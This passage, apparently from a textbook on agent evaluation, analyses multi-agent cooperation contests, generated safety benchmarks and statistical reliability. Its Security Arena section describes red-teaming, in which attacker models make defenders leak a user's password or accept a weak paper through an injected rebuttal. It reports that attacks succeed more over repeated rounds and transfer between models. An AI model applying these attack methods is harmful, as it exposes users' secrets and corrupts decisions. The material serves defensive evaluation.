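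Allelopathic Harvest shows how the bots can change what focal agents need to do. Its 16 players plant berries in three colours, and berries of a given colour ripen faster when there are more of them. In one scenario, four focal agents that prefer red join 12 bots that tend to plant green. In another, the bots tend to plant red. The rules and the focal agents' preferences are the same in both, but in the first scenario the focal agents need to go along with green.

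Both of these scenarios are in visitor mode, where the bots outnumber the focal agents. Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can recognise and follow local conventions. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots are present. Leibo and colleagues motivate the two modes with the example of a self-driving car company, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

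A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of one focal agent. In a chemistry game, one algorithm's agents did well together but poorly in this mode. Some had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

### The score per head

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents. For $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal,

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,E[R_i]$$

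Here $E[R_i]$ is player $i$'s expected total reward, and $c_i$ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot. If three focal agents earn 10, 20 and 30, the score is 20, whatever the bots earn. Focal agents can therefore raise their score in ways that reduce the bots' rewards. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the bots' average reward as a secondary measure. A developer would need this measure before calling an agent a good partner.

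Raw rewards differ greatly between games, so both versions of Melting Pot rescale them so that the worst agent on each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The agents compared include one that acts at random and an "exploiter" trained directly on that scenario with its bots. The exploiter's score indicates how well an agent could do with those partners, which is the kind of reference the refund desk needed.

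The rescaling sometimes fails. In a game called Coins, the random agent scored far below zero, which made every trained agent look good. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the random agent scored −100 and the best agent scored 5, an agent that scored 0 would have a rescaled score of about 95%. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play Coins, they found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. In other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so the scale had no useful upper end.

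### What new partners revealed

The clearest evidence of overfitting to partners comes from agents that Leibo and colleagues trained to maximise the group's average reward instead of their own. In Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation pays only if others cooperate too, two such "prosocial" algorithms did about as well among themselves as their selfish versions. With the held-out bots, their scores were closer to random. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. The selfish versions did better with the same bots, so the bots' difficulty alone cannot explain the result.

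The result did not carry over to the second version, where Agapiou and colleagues list Stag Hunt among the games in which prosocial agents did best. The ranking of algorithms also changed, with the simplest of the three main ones moving from last on average in 2021 to first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component for handling rewards of different sizes, which only one of the others had in 2021. They had also added scenarios and changed the computing setup, so a ranking from either version describes particular implementations on a particular set of games.

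Results from Melting Pot's games do not always come from tests with new partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and evaluated communicating agents on four of the original games but left out the test scenarios. That was reasonable for a study of cooperative performance, but its scores cannot show whether the agents could work with unfamiliar partners.

### The 2023 contest and what its score measured

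*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that used four of the substrates. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios. In a ten-day practice phase, 23 teams received scores on 12 held-out scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. The final ranking used 51 held-out scenarios. Eight teams beat the best baseline in each phase.

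Equal counts do not show that the same eight teams succeeded each time. The organisers also built the held-out scenarios to resemble the public ones, which made the final test easier to prepare for. The 12 practice scenarios made up almost a quarter of the final 51, so the teams already had some information about the final test.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who include organisers of the contest, questioned whether its final score measured cooperation. The organisers had marked each scenario for 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues kept the seven distinct demands associated with lower scores and estimated each entry's ability to meet them. They also estimated a "base chance" of success when a demand is absent.

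Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning entry used a policy hard-coded for the specific substrates. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

The base-chance result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In their model, the expected score on a scenario is a product of seven factors, one per demand:

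$$\Lambda=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho+\delta_j\,\theta_j\right]$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if demand $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet it, and $\rho$ is the base chance. Each absent demand contributes a factor of $\rho$. On a scenario with none of the seven demands, a base chance of 0.90 gives an expected score of 48% ($0.90^7$), and 0.95 gives 70%. Many demands occur in only a few scenarios, so an entry that is better at everything tends to get a higher base chance, whether or not it avoided cooperation. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge general competence as a possible explanation. They did not model differences between substrates, which could affect both estimates.

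The hard-coded winner is more informative because it shows that new partners alone did not test whether an agent could cooperate in a situation its developers had not prepared for. All four substrates were known in advance, so a team could write rules that worked with unfamiliar bots in those games but would be useless in a fifth.

### From pixels to conversation

The Concordia Contest changed the situations too. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In mixed-motive scenarios, the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master uses a language model to determine what happens.

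The Concordia Contest used five substrates. In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourites try to end up at the same pub. In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices. In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike, and in State Formation, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Reality Show is a series of classic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with conversation before each decision. The organisers ran scenarios in both resident and visitor modes.

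Every entry used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams submitted only the scaffold around it. This prevented richer teams from winning with a better model, but it means the results cover only one small model from 2024.

For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day to be scored on public development scenarios. Twenty-five teams entered the final evaluation, which used 14 held-out scenarios. These changed the time and place of each story, the number of players and the background agents, a few of which were deliberately uncooperative. The five underlying substrates stayed the same, so the held-out scenarios were new versions of familiar kinds of problems.

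Several participants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher on the development scenarios. Smith and colleagues consider overfitting a possible cause but give no development scores, so the size of the drop is unknown. Participants also complained that the evaluation model had changed during the contest, which could have shifted scores. Even if the size of the drop were known, it would not distinguish overfitting to stories from overfitting to partners, because the stories and partners changed together. Running the final agents on old stories with new partners, and on new stories with old partners, would have helped separate the two.

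### Persuasion and norm enforcement

The average held-out score in the Concordia Contest was 0.426, on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its theoretical maximum. That maximum may be unreachable with a stubborn partner, and the contest, unlike Melting Pot, had no agent trained on each scenario to show what score was achievable. The average therefore doesn't measure how much of the achievable cooperation the agents reached.

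The reported standard error of 0.005 is also too small for a claim about new scenarios. With 14 independent scenarios, the scenario averages would need a standard deviation of only about 0.02 (0.005 × √14) to produce it. The actual averages varied widely, and one was close to 0.9.

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each scenario with the abilities they thought it would require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the tags included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or norm enforcement, which means discouraging antisocial behaviour, for example by responding to a worker who keeps breaking a strike. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best entries from a baseline called the rational agent, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at norm enforcement. Only five entries were clearly better than the baseline.

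The organisers fixed the tags in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results. But five substrates are too few to separate this many abilities. In the paper's list, every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion tag, so a low score for "persuasion" could reflect anything that makes the other four harder than Haggling. The coordination tag appears only on Pub Coordination, and the tag for following conventions only on Reality Show. To isolate persuasion, the organisers would need pairs of scenarios that differ in little else, such as a pub evening where the friends already agree and one where someone has to persuade the others.

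Some failures had more to do with the language model than with social skill. An LLM review of the logs found agents that lost track of their task, and participants often saw an agent say one thing and then do another. A stronger model might avoid many of these errors even if the scaffold's strategy did not improve.

### Elo ranking

Smith and colleagues ranked the entries mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess. If agents A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the standard formula predicts that A beats B with probability

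$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each result, A's rating changes by $K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the step size. An unexpected win therefore earns more points than an expected one. In the first round of the contest, entries faced the organisers' background agents rather than each other, so a win presumably means a higher score on the same scenario. Smith and colleagues chose Elo because the scenarios' randomised settings made raw scores hard to compare.

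The top six entries had ratings from 1558 to 1588. On the standard Elo scale, a 30-point lead means winning 54% of the time. Only the top five advanced, and the fifth was four points ahead of the sixth, a lead that means winning 50.6% of the time.

Four other ranking methods, applied to the same results, gave different orders. The entry cgcal, which later won, was fourth by Elo and second by Copeland's method, which counts the rivals an entry beats and gives half a point for a tie. It was eighth by Ranked Pairs and 13th by a method that does not average repeated runs. It would have missed the final under two of the five methods.

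Elo also assumes a consistent order of strength. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, Elo gives all three about the same rating and wrongly predicts an even match for every pair. The contest's Copeland scores show that some inconsistency of this kind occurred. The first of the 26 agents (25 entries and the baseline) scored 25, and the next two scored 23 each. In a consistent order, those two would have scored 24 and 23, or 23.5 each if they were tied.

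### Cross-play

The final round used cross-play, in which agents by different designers play in the same scenario. It included the top five and the rational-agent baseline. Ratings depend on which agents are in the group, so only differences within a column of the table are meaningful.

| Agent | Elo, first round | Elo, cross-play | Cross-play rank by Elo | Cross-play rank by Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
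| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 4 | 5 |
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 1 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 5 | 6 |

MegaMind went from first to last by Elo, and its predicted chance of beating the baseline fell from 65% to 46%. Yet it ranked fourth by Copeland's method and beat the baseline in most direct comparisons. The Copeland scores in this round ran from 5 to 0 without a tie, so inconsistent pairwise results cannot explain why the two methods disagree. Elo combines an agent's results against all rivals into one number, so heavy losses to the leaders can push an agent below one that it usually beats.

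The two agents' designs may explain the reversal. MegaMind's developers had it choose a personality to counter its opponents, whereas cgcal looked for common ground while still considering its own profit. Countering fixed background agents could be easier than countering other contestants. But the first-round ratings were so close that chance could also have reshuffled the top five, and Smith and colleagues give no intervals for the Elo ratings. The evidence is stronger that cgcal won the cross-play, since it came first under all four methods they applied to it. Repeating the cross-play several times would show how much of the remaining order was due to chance.

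### Whose partners, and whose cooperation?

In Melting Pot and the first round of the Concordia Contest, the people who designed the situations also built the background agents. These agents use strategies the designers thought of, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. An agent can do well with all of them and still fail with a partner that misunderstands the task or changes its plan halfway. Cross-play helps because other teams write the partners. In Concordia, though, all of the partners used the same small language model, and teams had watched the same leaderboard and copied ideas from the leaders, so the finalists were probably more alike than agents from unrelated companies would be.

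Developers of a small benchmark can do something similar with little effort by asking several colleagues who have not seen the payments agent to each write an intake agent, preferably using different language models. The number of new partners matters as much as the number of disputes, because 100 disputes with one new partner show only how the payments agent performs with that partner.

The situations are also a small sample. Scenarios from one substrate share a story and a payoff structure. If results on scenarios from the same substrate had a correlation of 0.5, the 14 held-out scenarios would provide about as much information as seven independent ones, which is very little for a claim about cooperation in general.

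The designers also decide what counts as cooperation. In Labor Collective Action, an agent cooperates by joining the strike, because enough strikers can win higher wages for all the workers, but the boss would see the same agent as organising a conflict. Two merchants who agree to keep prices high would also be cooperating, at their customers' expense. A high score shows that an agent found the joint gains the designers intended for the group they chose. Whether it is a good agent to deploy depends on how it affects people outside that group, which neither the focal return in Melting Pot nor the Elo ratings in Concordia measure.

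## Generated and replayed attacks in Security Arena

The background agents in Melting Pot and the Concordia Contest use strategies that their designers chose in advance, whereas a person attacking a system studies its replies and changes approach. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested language models against opponents that adapt in this way, using a benchmark called Security Arena in which one model attacks and another defends. The researchers selected the scenarios, but the attacking model writes its attacks during the test. This is adversarial test generation, and its results depend on the attacker's skill in searching for attacks as well as the defender's ability to resist them.

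### Scenarios and battles

Each scenario gives the defender a role, a task and a rule it must not break, and gives the attacker control over one part of the defender's input. In the memleak scenario, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains another user's password, and the attacker wins if the password appears in the reply. In paperaccept, the defender makes the final recommendation on a conference paper with low review scores. The attacker controls the author's rebuttal and wins if the defender accepts the paper. A program checks each reply, so the attack results do not depend on an LLM judge.

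A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and stops at the attacker's first success. Each round, the attacker receives its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender starts each round in a new session, without the earlier rounds in its context. It also has no tools, so an attack succeeds by getting it to write something prohibited, not by getting it to take an action such as moving money or unlocking a door.

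Security Arena has 10 development scenarios and 21 held-out ones. GPT-4o-mini proposed concepts for them, which Jain and colleagues revised or rejected. They turned the surviving concepts into code and tried three pairings: the same model on both sides, a strong attacker (GPT-5.2) against a weak defender (GPT-4o-mini), and the reverse. When both sides used the same model, they aimed for the attacker to win 30–70% of battles. This target is sensible for comparing models, because a scenario that attackers always or never win cannot show which of two defenders is stronger. However, the average success rate partly reflects the difficulty the researchers aimed for.

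The first round of calibration used ten runs per pairing, too few to confirm that a pairing was evenly matched. Five wins out of ten gives a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 76%. Difficulty also depends on the models. Jain and colleagues later ran 50 battles per scenario with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on both sides. Only one of the 21 scenarios had a success rate between 30% and 70%, while seven were above 70% and nine were below 20%.

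### Nine pairings of attacker and defender

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each of the 9 pairings fought five battles in each of the 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles. The table gives the percentage of battles that the attacker won.

| Attacker | Opus defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini defends | All defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
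| Opus | 14.3 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemini | 6.7 | 6.7 | 22.9 | 12.1 |
| All attackers | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

Changing the attacker made at least as much difference as changing the defender. A developer who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have found all three defenders fairly secure. This may be partly because attacking models sometimes refuse to attack, which Jain and colleagues list as a limitation.

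Security Arena also reports that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But it counted two inputs as the same only if their text was identical, and no two were, so the combined counts are just the number of wins from three times as many battles. The number of scenarios in which each attacker won at least once is better evidence that the attackers complement one another. Opus won in 13 scenarios, Gemini in 9 and GPT-5.4 in 3, and together they won in 15. In one of the two scenarios where Opus never won, GPT-5.4 won 8 of 15 battles.

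### One round or fifteen

Jain and colleagues rescored the same battles as if they had ended earlier. The table gives the attackers' success rate against each defender.

| Rounds counted | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test with only one attempt would have made all three models look nearly immune. Attack success rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to limit computation, so a longer test would probably find higher rates. The ranking of Opus and GPT-5.4 also reversed between rounds 10 and 15, though the final difference between them could easily be due to chance.

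Extra attempts help even an attacker that learns nothing. If every round succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds is

$$1-(1-p)^{15}$$

Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles in the first round, so $p$ is about 0.3% and the formula gives 4.7%. The observed rate was 11.4%, which suggests that attackers learned from the replies, but three wins are too few to estimate $p$ precisely. The upper end of the Wilson interval for $p$ is 0.9%, which would give 13% without any learning.

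A separate experiment gives better evidence. Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the usual record of earlier attempts and replies and withheld it from others. Both groups had 15 attempts per battle. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won 0 of 36. The 95% interval for the win rate without the record reaches only 9.6%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

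The experiment covers only three scenarios, and Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, so the size of the benefit could be quite different with other scenarios or attackers. Some of the benefit may also come from the scoring program's feedback, which was included in the record but would not be available to a real attacker. In a scenario such as memleak, however, an attacker can see without that feedback whether the reply contains a password.

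Attacks also succeeded less often when the defender could remember earlier rounds. With Opus attacking in three scenarios, successes fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17 when the defender had this memory, and to 8 when the attacker's instructions also took it into account. Almost all of the first drop came from a scenario about meeting notes, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1. They fell from 13 to 11 in memleak and stayed at 5 in paperaccept. The standard protocol thus suits a system that treats each message as a new conversation. The refund desk talks with a customer over several messages, so its developers should test it with the conversation intact.

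### Replaying frozen attacks

Live attacks are expensive, and each defender faces different ones. A cheaper method is to save successful attacks and run the same set against every new system. To test this method, Jain and colleagues took the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed each sequence unchanged, three times against each of the three models. The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) on the model they had defeated before and in 44 of 372 trials (11.8%) on the other two.

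| Attacks found against | Replayed on Opus | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (12 sequences) | 16 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 1 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemini (38 sequences) | 3 of 114 | 6 of 114 | 84 of 114 |

A new system has an unfair advantage on such a set because nobody searched for its weaknesses while building the set. The counts above show how large the advantage can be. The next table treats each model in turn as new by leaving out the attacks found against it.

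| Newcomer | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 2.7% | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.3% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 23.6% | 41.7% | 40.3% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar rates in live battles, but Opus looks almost eight times as secure as GPT-5.4 when Opus is the newcomer, and less secure when GPT-5.4 is. Even Gemini, which lost the most live battles, comes out slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 when Gemini is the newcomer. These percentages are imprecise because two of the models contributed only 12 sequences each, but the newcomer has the advantage in all three comparisons.

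A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new system is secure, though a high rate does reveal a weakness. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often against Gemini as against GPT-5.4 itself, so some attacks transfer very well.

Frozen attacks are more useful for checking whether a known weakness has returned, but this also requires a baseline, because a third of the replays failed even on the original target. Models vary their answers, and each attack was included because it had worked once, perhaps by luck. The replays also used a generic system prompt, which may have contributed to the failures. If the refund desk's developers saved 60 successful attacks, changed a prompt and found that only 40 still worked, the change may have had no effect, since about 40 would be expected to work anyway at the rate in this experiment. Replaying the attacks several times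 on the old version would provide the baseline.

### Opposite weaknesses behind the same average

In the main experiment, Opus lost 9 of its 15 battles in memleak and none in paperaccept, while Gemini lost 1 of 15 in memleak and 8 of 15 in paperaccept. Each lost 9 of 30 battles in total, so the average over these two scenarios makes them look equally secure. With only 15 battles per model in each scenario, the difference between scenarios could be partly luck, so Jain and colleagues ran two larger samples. The first again used all three attackers, and the second used only Opus as the attacker. The table shows the battles each defender lost.

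| Scenario and sample | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| memleak, main experiment | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| memleak, three attackers | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| memleak, Opus attacks | 38 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| paperaccept, main experiment | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| paperaccept, three attackers | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| paperaccept, Opus attacks | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

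Opus remained the weakest defender in memleak and Gemini the weakest in paperaccept. Jain and colleagues caution that they chose these two scenarios for larger samples after seeing the first results. Gaps that stand out in a small sample are often exaggerated, but these persisted in new battles, which is good evidence that they are real. Because of how the two scenarios were chosen, they can't be used to estimate how often defenders have opposite weaknesses in general. Across all 21 scenarios, agreement about the order of the defenders was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but small samples would lower that figure even if the true order were fairly consistent.

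Finding a weakness also depends on the attacker. In the larger three-attacker sample of paperaccept, Gemini lost 15 of 20 battles when another copy of Gemini attacked, 11 of 20 when Opus attacked, and none of 20 when GPT-5.4 attacked.

Developers need to know which weakness they have, because a defence can fix one and leave the other. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Over six scenarios, attackers' wins fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70, a drop of 15 percentage points. In paperaccept they fell from 13 of 45 to 0, but in memleak they stayed at 18 of 45, so the added paragraph would not help a developer worried about leaked passwords.

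The average also depends heavily on one support-ticket scenario, which accounts for 30 of the 108 attacker wins in the main experiment. Without it, Opus and GPT-5.4 would each have lost 17 of 300 battles. In this scenario, the defender loses if a certain referral code appears in any draft reply, including a reply to the attacker's own ticket, although a shop might care only whether the code reached other customers.

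Opus lost fewer battles than GPT-5.4 under the main scoring rule (25 against 30), but more under a broader rule (48 against 34) that checks the whole output for prohibited text, including quotations and refusals. The broader rule catches leaks that the main rule misses, but it also penalises a defender for repeating something the attacker already knew, so people still have to decide what counts as harm even though automatic scoring is consistent.

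A defender that refused every request would never lose a battle, much as the empty agent passed refusal tasks in τ-bench. Jain and colleagues checked for this in an open competition where teams built defending scaffolds around gpt-oss-20b. An LLM judge scored the defenders' replies to ordinary requests, and the median team passed 96.6% of these on the first attempt. Attacks on one team succeeded 8.5% of the time, and the team passed 97.8% of ordinary requests, so its security did not come from refusing everything. This evidence is indirect because the ordinary requests came from the development scenarios and the teams may have changed their scaffolds before the final battles.

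### Fuzzing multi-agent programs

Security Arena searches for messages that make a model break a rule. A multi-agent program can also fail without an attacker, for example when two agents wait for each other. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such failures by fuzzing, which means running a program many times with automatically varied inputs or settings. The tool uses a language model to read the program's code and write down what each agent should do, which tools it may call, in what order the agents should speak and when they should stop. It then varies the agents' models, sampling temperature or starting order. Coverage guides the search, so the tool favours variations that produce new behaviour.

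Hui and colleagues tested 16 small open-source programs and reported 61 failures, five of them crashes. In one program that makes short videos, the director agent could not end the work because a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row. A tester who checked only for crashes would miss this fault. Three conventional fuzzing tools each found two to six crashes, but they could not recognise other kinds of failure, so the totals are not a fair comparison of how well the tools search.

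Two researchers independently checked the specifications the language model wrote, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 61 of the 64 parts correct, with a kappa of 0.85. For the reported failures, Hui and colleagues describe only a review by a second language model, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The tool reported 67 failures other than crashes with Gemini 3 Pro and 56 with GPT-4.1. Gemini could have found more real faults or raised more false alarms.

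The specification comes from the program's own prompts and code, so a program that follows a bad instruction will still pass. When the tool replaces an agent's model, it may also find failures that never occur in the version users run.

### Generated scenarios and human checks

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates the scenarios as well as the inputs. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, tests whether agents follow laws and security rules under pressure. (*MAC-Bench* (2026), a set of 48 collaboration tasks, is a different benchmark with the same name.) Language models extracted 847 rules from sources such as European privacy law and wrote 4,128 scenarios in which breaking a rule would help to finish a task. For each test, another model builds new databases, files and software services, so an agent can't succeed by remembering a published test.

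Under strong pressure, GPT-5 agents completed 98.2% of the tasks but had a compliance rate of only 35.2%. Either a fixed program or an LLM judge audits the trace for violations. Zhao and colleagues do not report any human check of the extracted rules, the scenarios or the audits. If a model misread a legal exception, the benchmark would count lawful behaviour as a violation in every scenario built on that rule. Running more than 20,640 tests per model does not correct such mistakes. The runs are also far from independent, because each rule has about five scenarios and each scenario has about five versions.

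Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave people a larger role in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They divided the risks of agents into 16 types, and experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each. GPT-5.4 used these as examples to write 100 more per type. Another language model scored the candidates, and a selection rule kept 60 per type, removing poor ones and limiting how many had similar settings. With the experts' seven, this made 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in total. Experts then inspected a sample, and people separately checked the LLM judge's verdicts on whether agents had behaved safely.

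Across 12 models, the judge found unsafe behaviour in 47.1% of runs on average. The human checks make it more credible that these were genuine failures. But GPT-5.4 wrote most of the scenarios, built their tools, played the attacker and served as the main judge, so its blind spots could affect every stage. The 960 generated scenarios were also based on 112 written by experts. If they resemble those examples as closely as Qiu's mathematics problems resembled their templates, a confidence interval calculated as if all 1,072 scenarios were independent would be much too narrow.

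A useful compromise for a small benchmark is to have a model propose variations and have people check that each one they keep is free of the kinds of fault found in the airline tasks.

### Selecting cases by difficulty

People who build small benchmarks often want difficult cases, because easy ones reveal few faults. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) measured how this preference affects results. Using published results from ten agent benchmarks, they compared ways of choosing a subset of the tasks. One method had a language model rate each task's difficulty from its description alone, then selected the tasks it rated hardest.

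On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the researchers selected 100. The table gives the median results for 13 agents.

| Selection method | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 3.3 points |
| Rated most difficult | 53.0 | 25.8 points |
| Spread across task categories | 29.0 | 1.8 points |

Choosing difficult tasks nearly doubled the number of failures, which helps a developer looking for faults. But a typical agent failed about half the tasks in that subset and only about 27% of the full benchmark, so treating the subset as a fair sample would greatly overstate the agent's failure rate. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty caused a similar problem, with an error of 12.6 points when Asgari and colleagues picked the tasks that other agents passed about half the time. Security Arena's target of 30–70% success also favors tasks of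 medium difficulty.

On the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a random selection of ten gave a score 10.8 points off the score for all 50, and the difficult selection was off by 14.0. With so few tasks, no selection method was a good substitute for running the full set.

The full benchmark is the reference in this study, so the errors show how poorly hard tasks represent the set they came from. They do not show how often agents fail in actual use, which depends on the mix of situations, just as the refund desk's 50% became 84% with more routine requests. Let $q_i$ be the share of actual use that belongs to situation $i$, $s_i$ its share of the test set, and $f_i$ the system's failure rate in that situation. The two overall failure rates are

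$$F_{\text{use}}=\sum_i q_i f_i,\qquad F_{\text{test}}=\sum_i s_i f_i$$

For example, suppose 90% of the refund desk's conversations are routine, 9.9% are disputes and 0.1% are attempts at manipulation, with failure rates of 2%, 20% and 60% respectively. The desk then fails in 3.8% of all conversations, but in 60% of a test set made only of manipulation attempts. If a new prompt reduces failures under manipulation to 10%, the failure rate falls by 50 percentage points on the test set and by 0.05 points overall.

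Developers could correct for an unrepresentative test by weighting each result by $q_i/s_i$, the situation's share of real use divided by its share of the test. This requires knowing how common each situation is and testing all of them. A search for failures doesn't measure how common situations are, and it concentrates on attacks that succeed, leaving the rest of the system's use untested.

Rare failures may still matter most, because a single successful message could cost the shop thousands of pounds, and once one customer finds it, others can copy it. The share of manipulation attempts would then rise, so even an accurate estimate from last month's conversations could soon be wrong. Security Arena's 11.4% cannot replace such an estimate, because it is the share of battles that three attackers won in 21 chosen scenarios. To estimate losses, the shop would need to sample its conversations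 regularly and keep generating new attacks against the current version of the desk.

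## Tasks and scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Language models can now write thousands of new cases for a benchmark that has only 30 or 50. Adding cases reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases, but if they all run in the same scaffold, it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the scaffold.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine public agent benchmarks, using more than one scaffold on several of them. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Four of the benchmarks are about as small as a typical hand-built set. AssistantBench has 33 web-research tasks on the leaderboard, CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 programming tasks. The fourth is the set of 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, including the faulty ones.

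Some scaffolds work better than others for nearly every model. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a scaffold designed for programming beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. This affects the models' scores but not necessarily their ranking. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, the ranking depended on the scaffold. Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so a test with only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models, however many websites it included.

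### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for behavioural measurements, splits the variation in scores according to its sources. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to HAL. Each run either passes or fails, so they model the log-odds of success, which are 0 for a 50% chance, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. For task $i$, model $m$ and scaffold $a$,

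$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta+u_i+u_m+u_a+u_{im}+u_{ia}+u_{ma}$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall level, $u_i$ is how easy the task is, $u_m$ is how good the model is, and $u_a$ is how good the scaffold is. The other three terms are interactions. A generally strong model that is bad with dates has a low $u_{im}$ on the leaking-kettle case. A model that does well only when its scaffold makes it write a plan first has a high $u_{ma}$ with that scaffold.

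If all the models face the same tasks in the same scaffolds, then a hard task or a poor scaffold lowers every model equally and leaves their order unchanged. Only effects that differ between models can disturb the ranking. Its reliability is

$$E\rho_M^2=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_{IMA,e}^2}{n_i\,n_a}}$$

- $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, which is what the ranking should detect.
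- $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance of the model-task interaction ("I" stands for item), and $n_i$ is the number of tasks.
- $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance of the model-scaffold interaction ("A" stands for agent), and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds.
- $\sigma_{IMA,e}^2$ is the residual. It combines chance differences between runs with effects peculiar to one model on one task in one scaffold. The log-odds model fixes it at $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29.

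The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the squared correlation between the models' measured performance and their average performance over all tasks and scaffolds of the kinds sampled.

In an invented example, the variance between models is 1, the model-task variance is 1, the model-scaffold variance is 0.5 and the residual is 3.29. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033), or about 0.77. The table shows the reliability of other designs.

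| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.90 |

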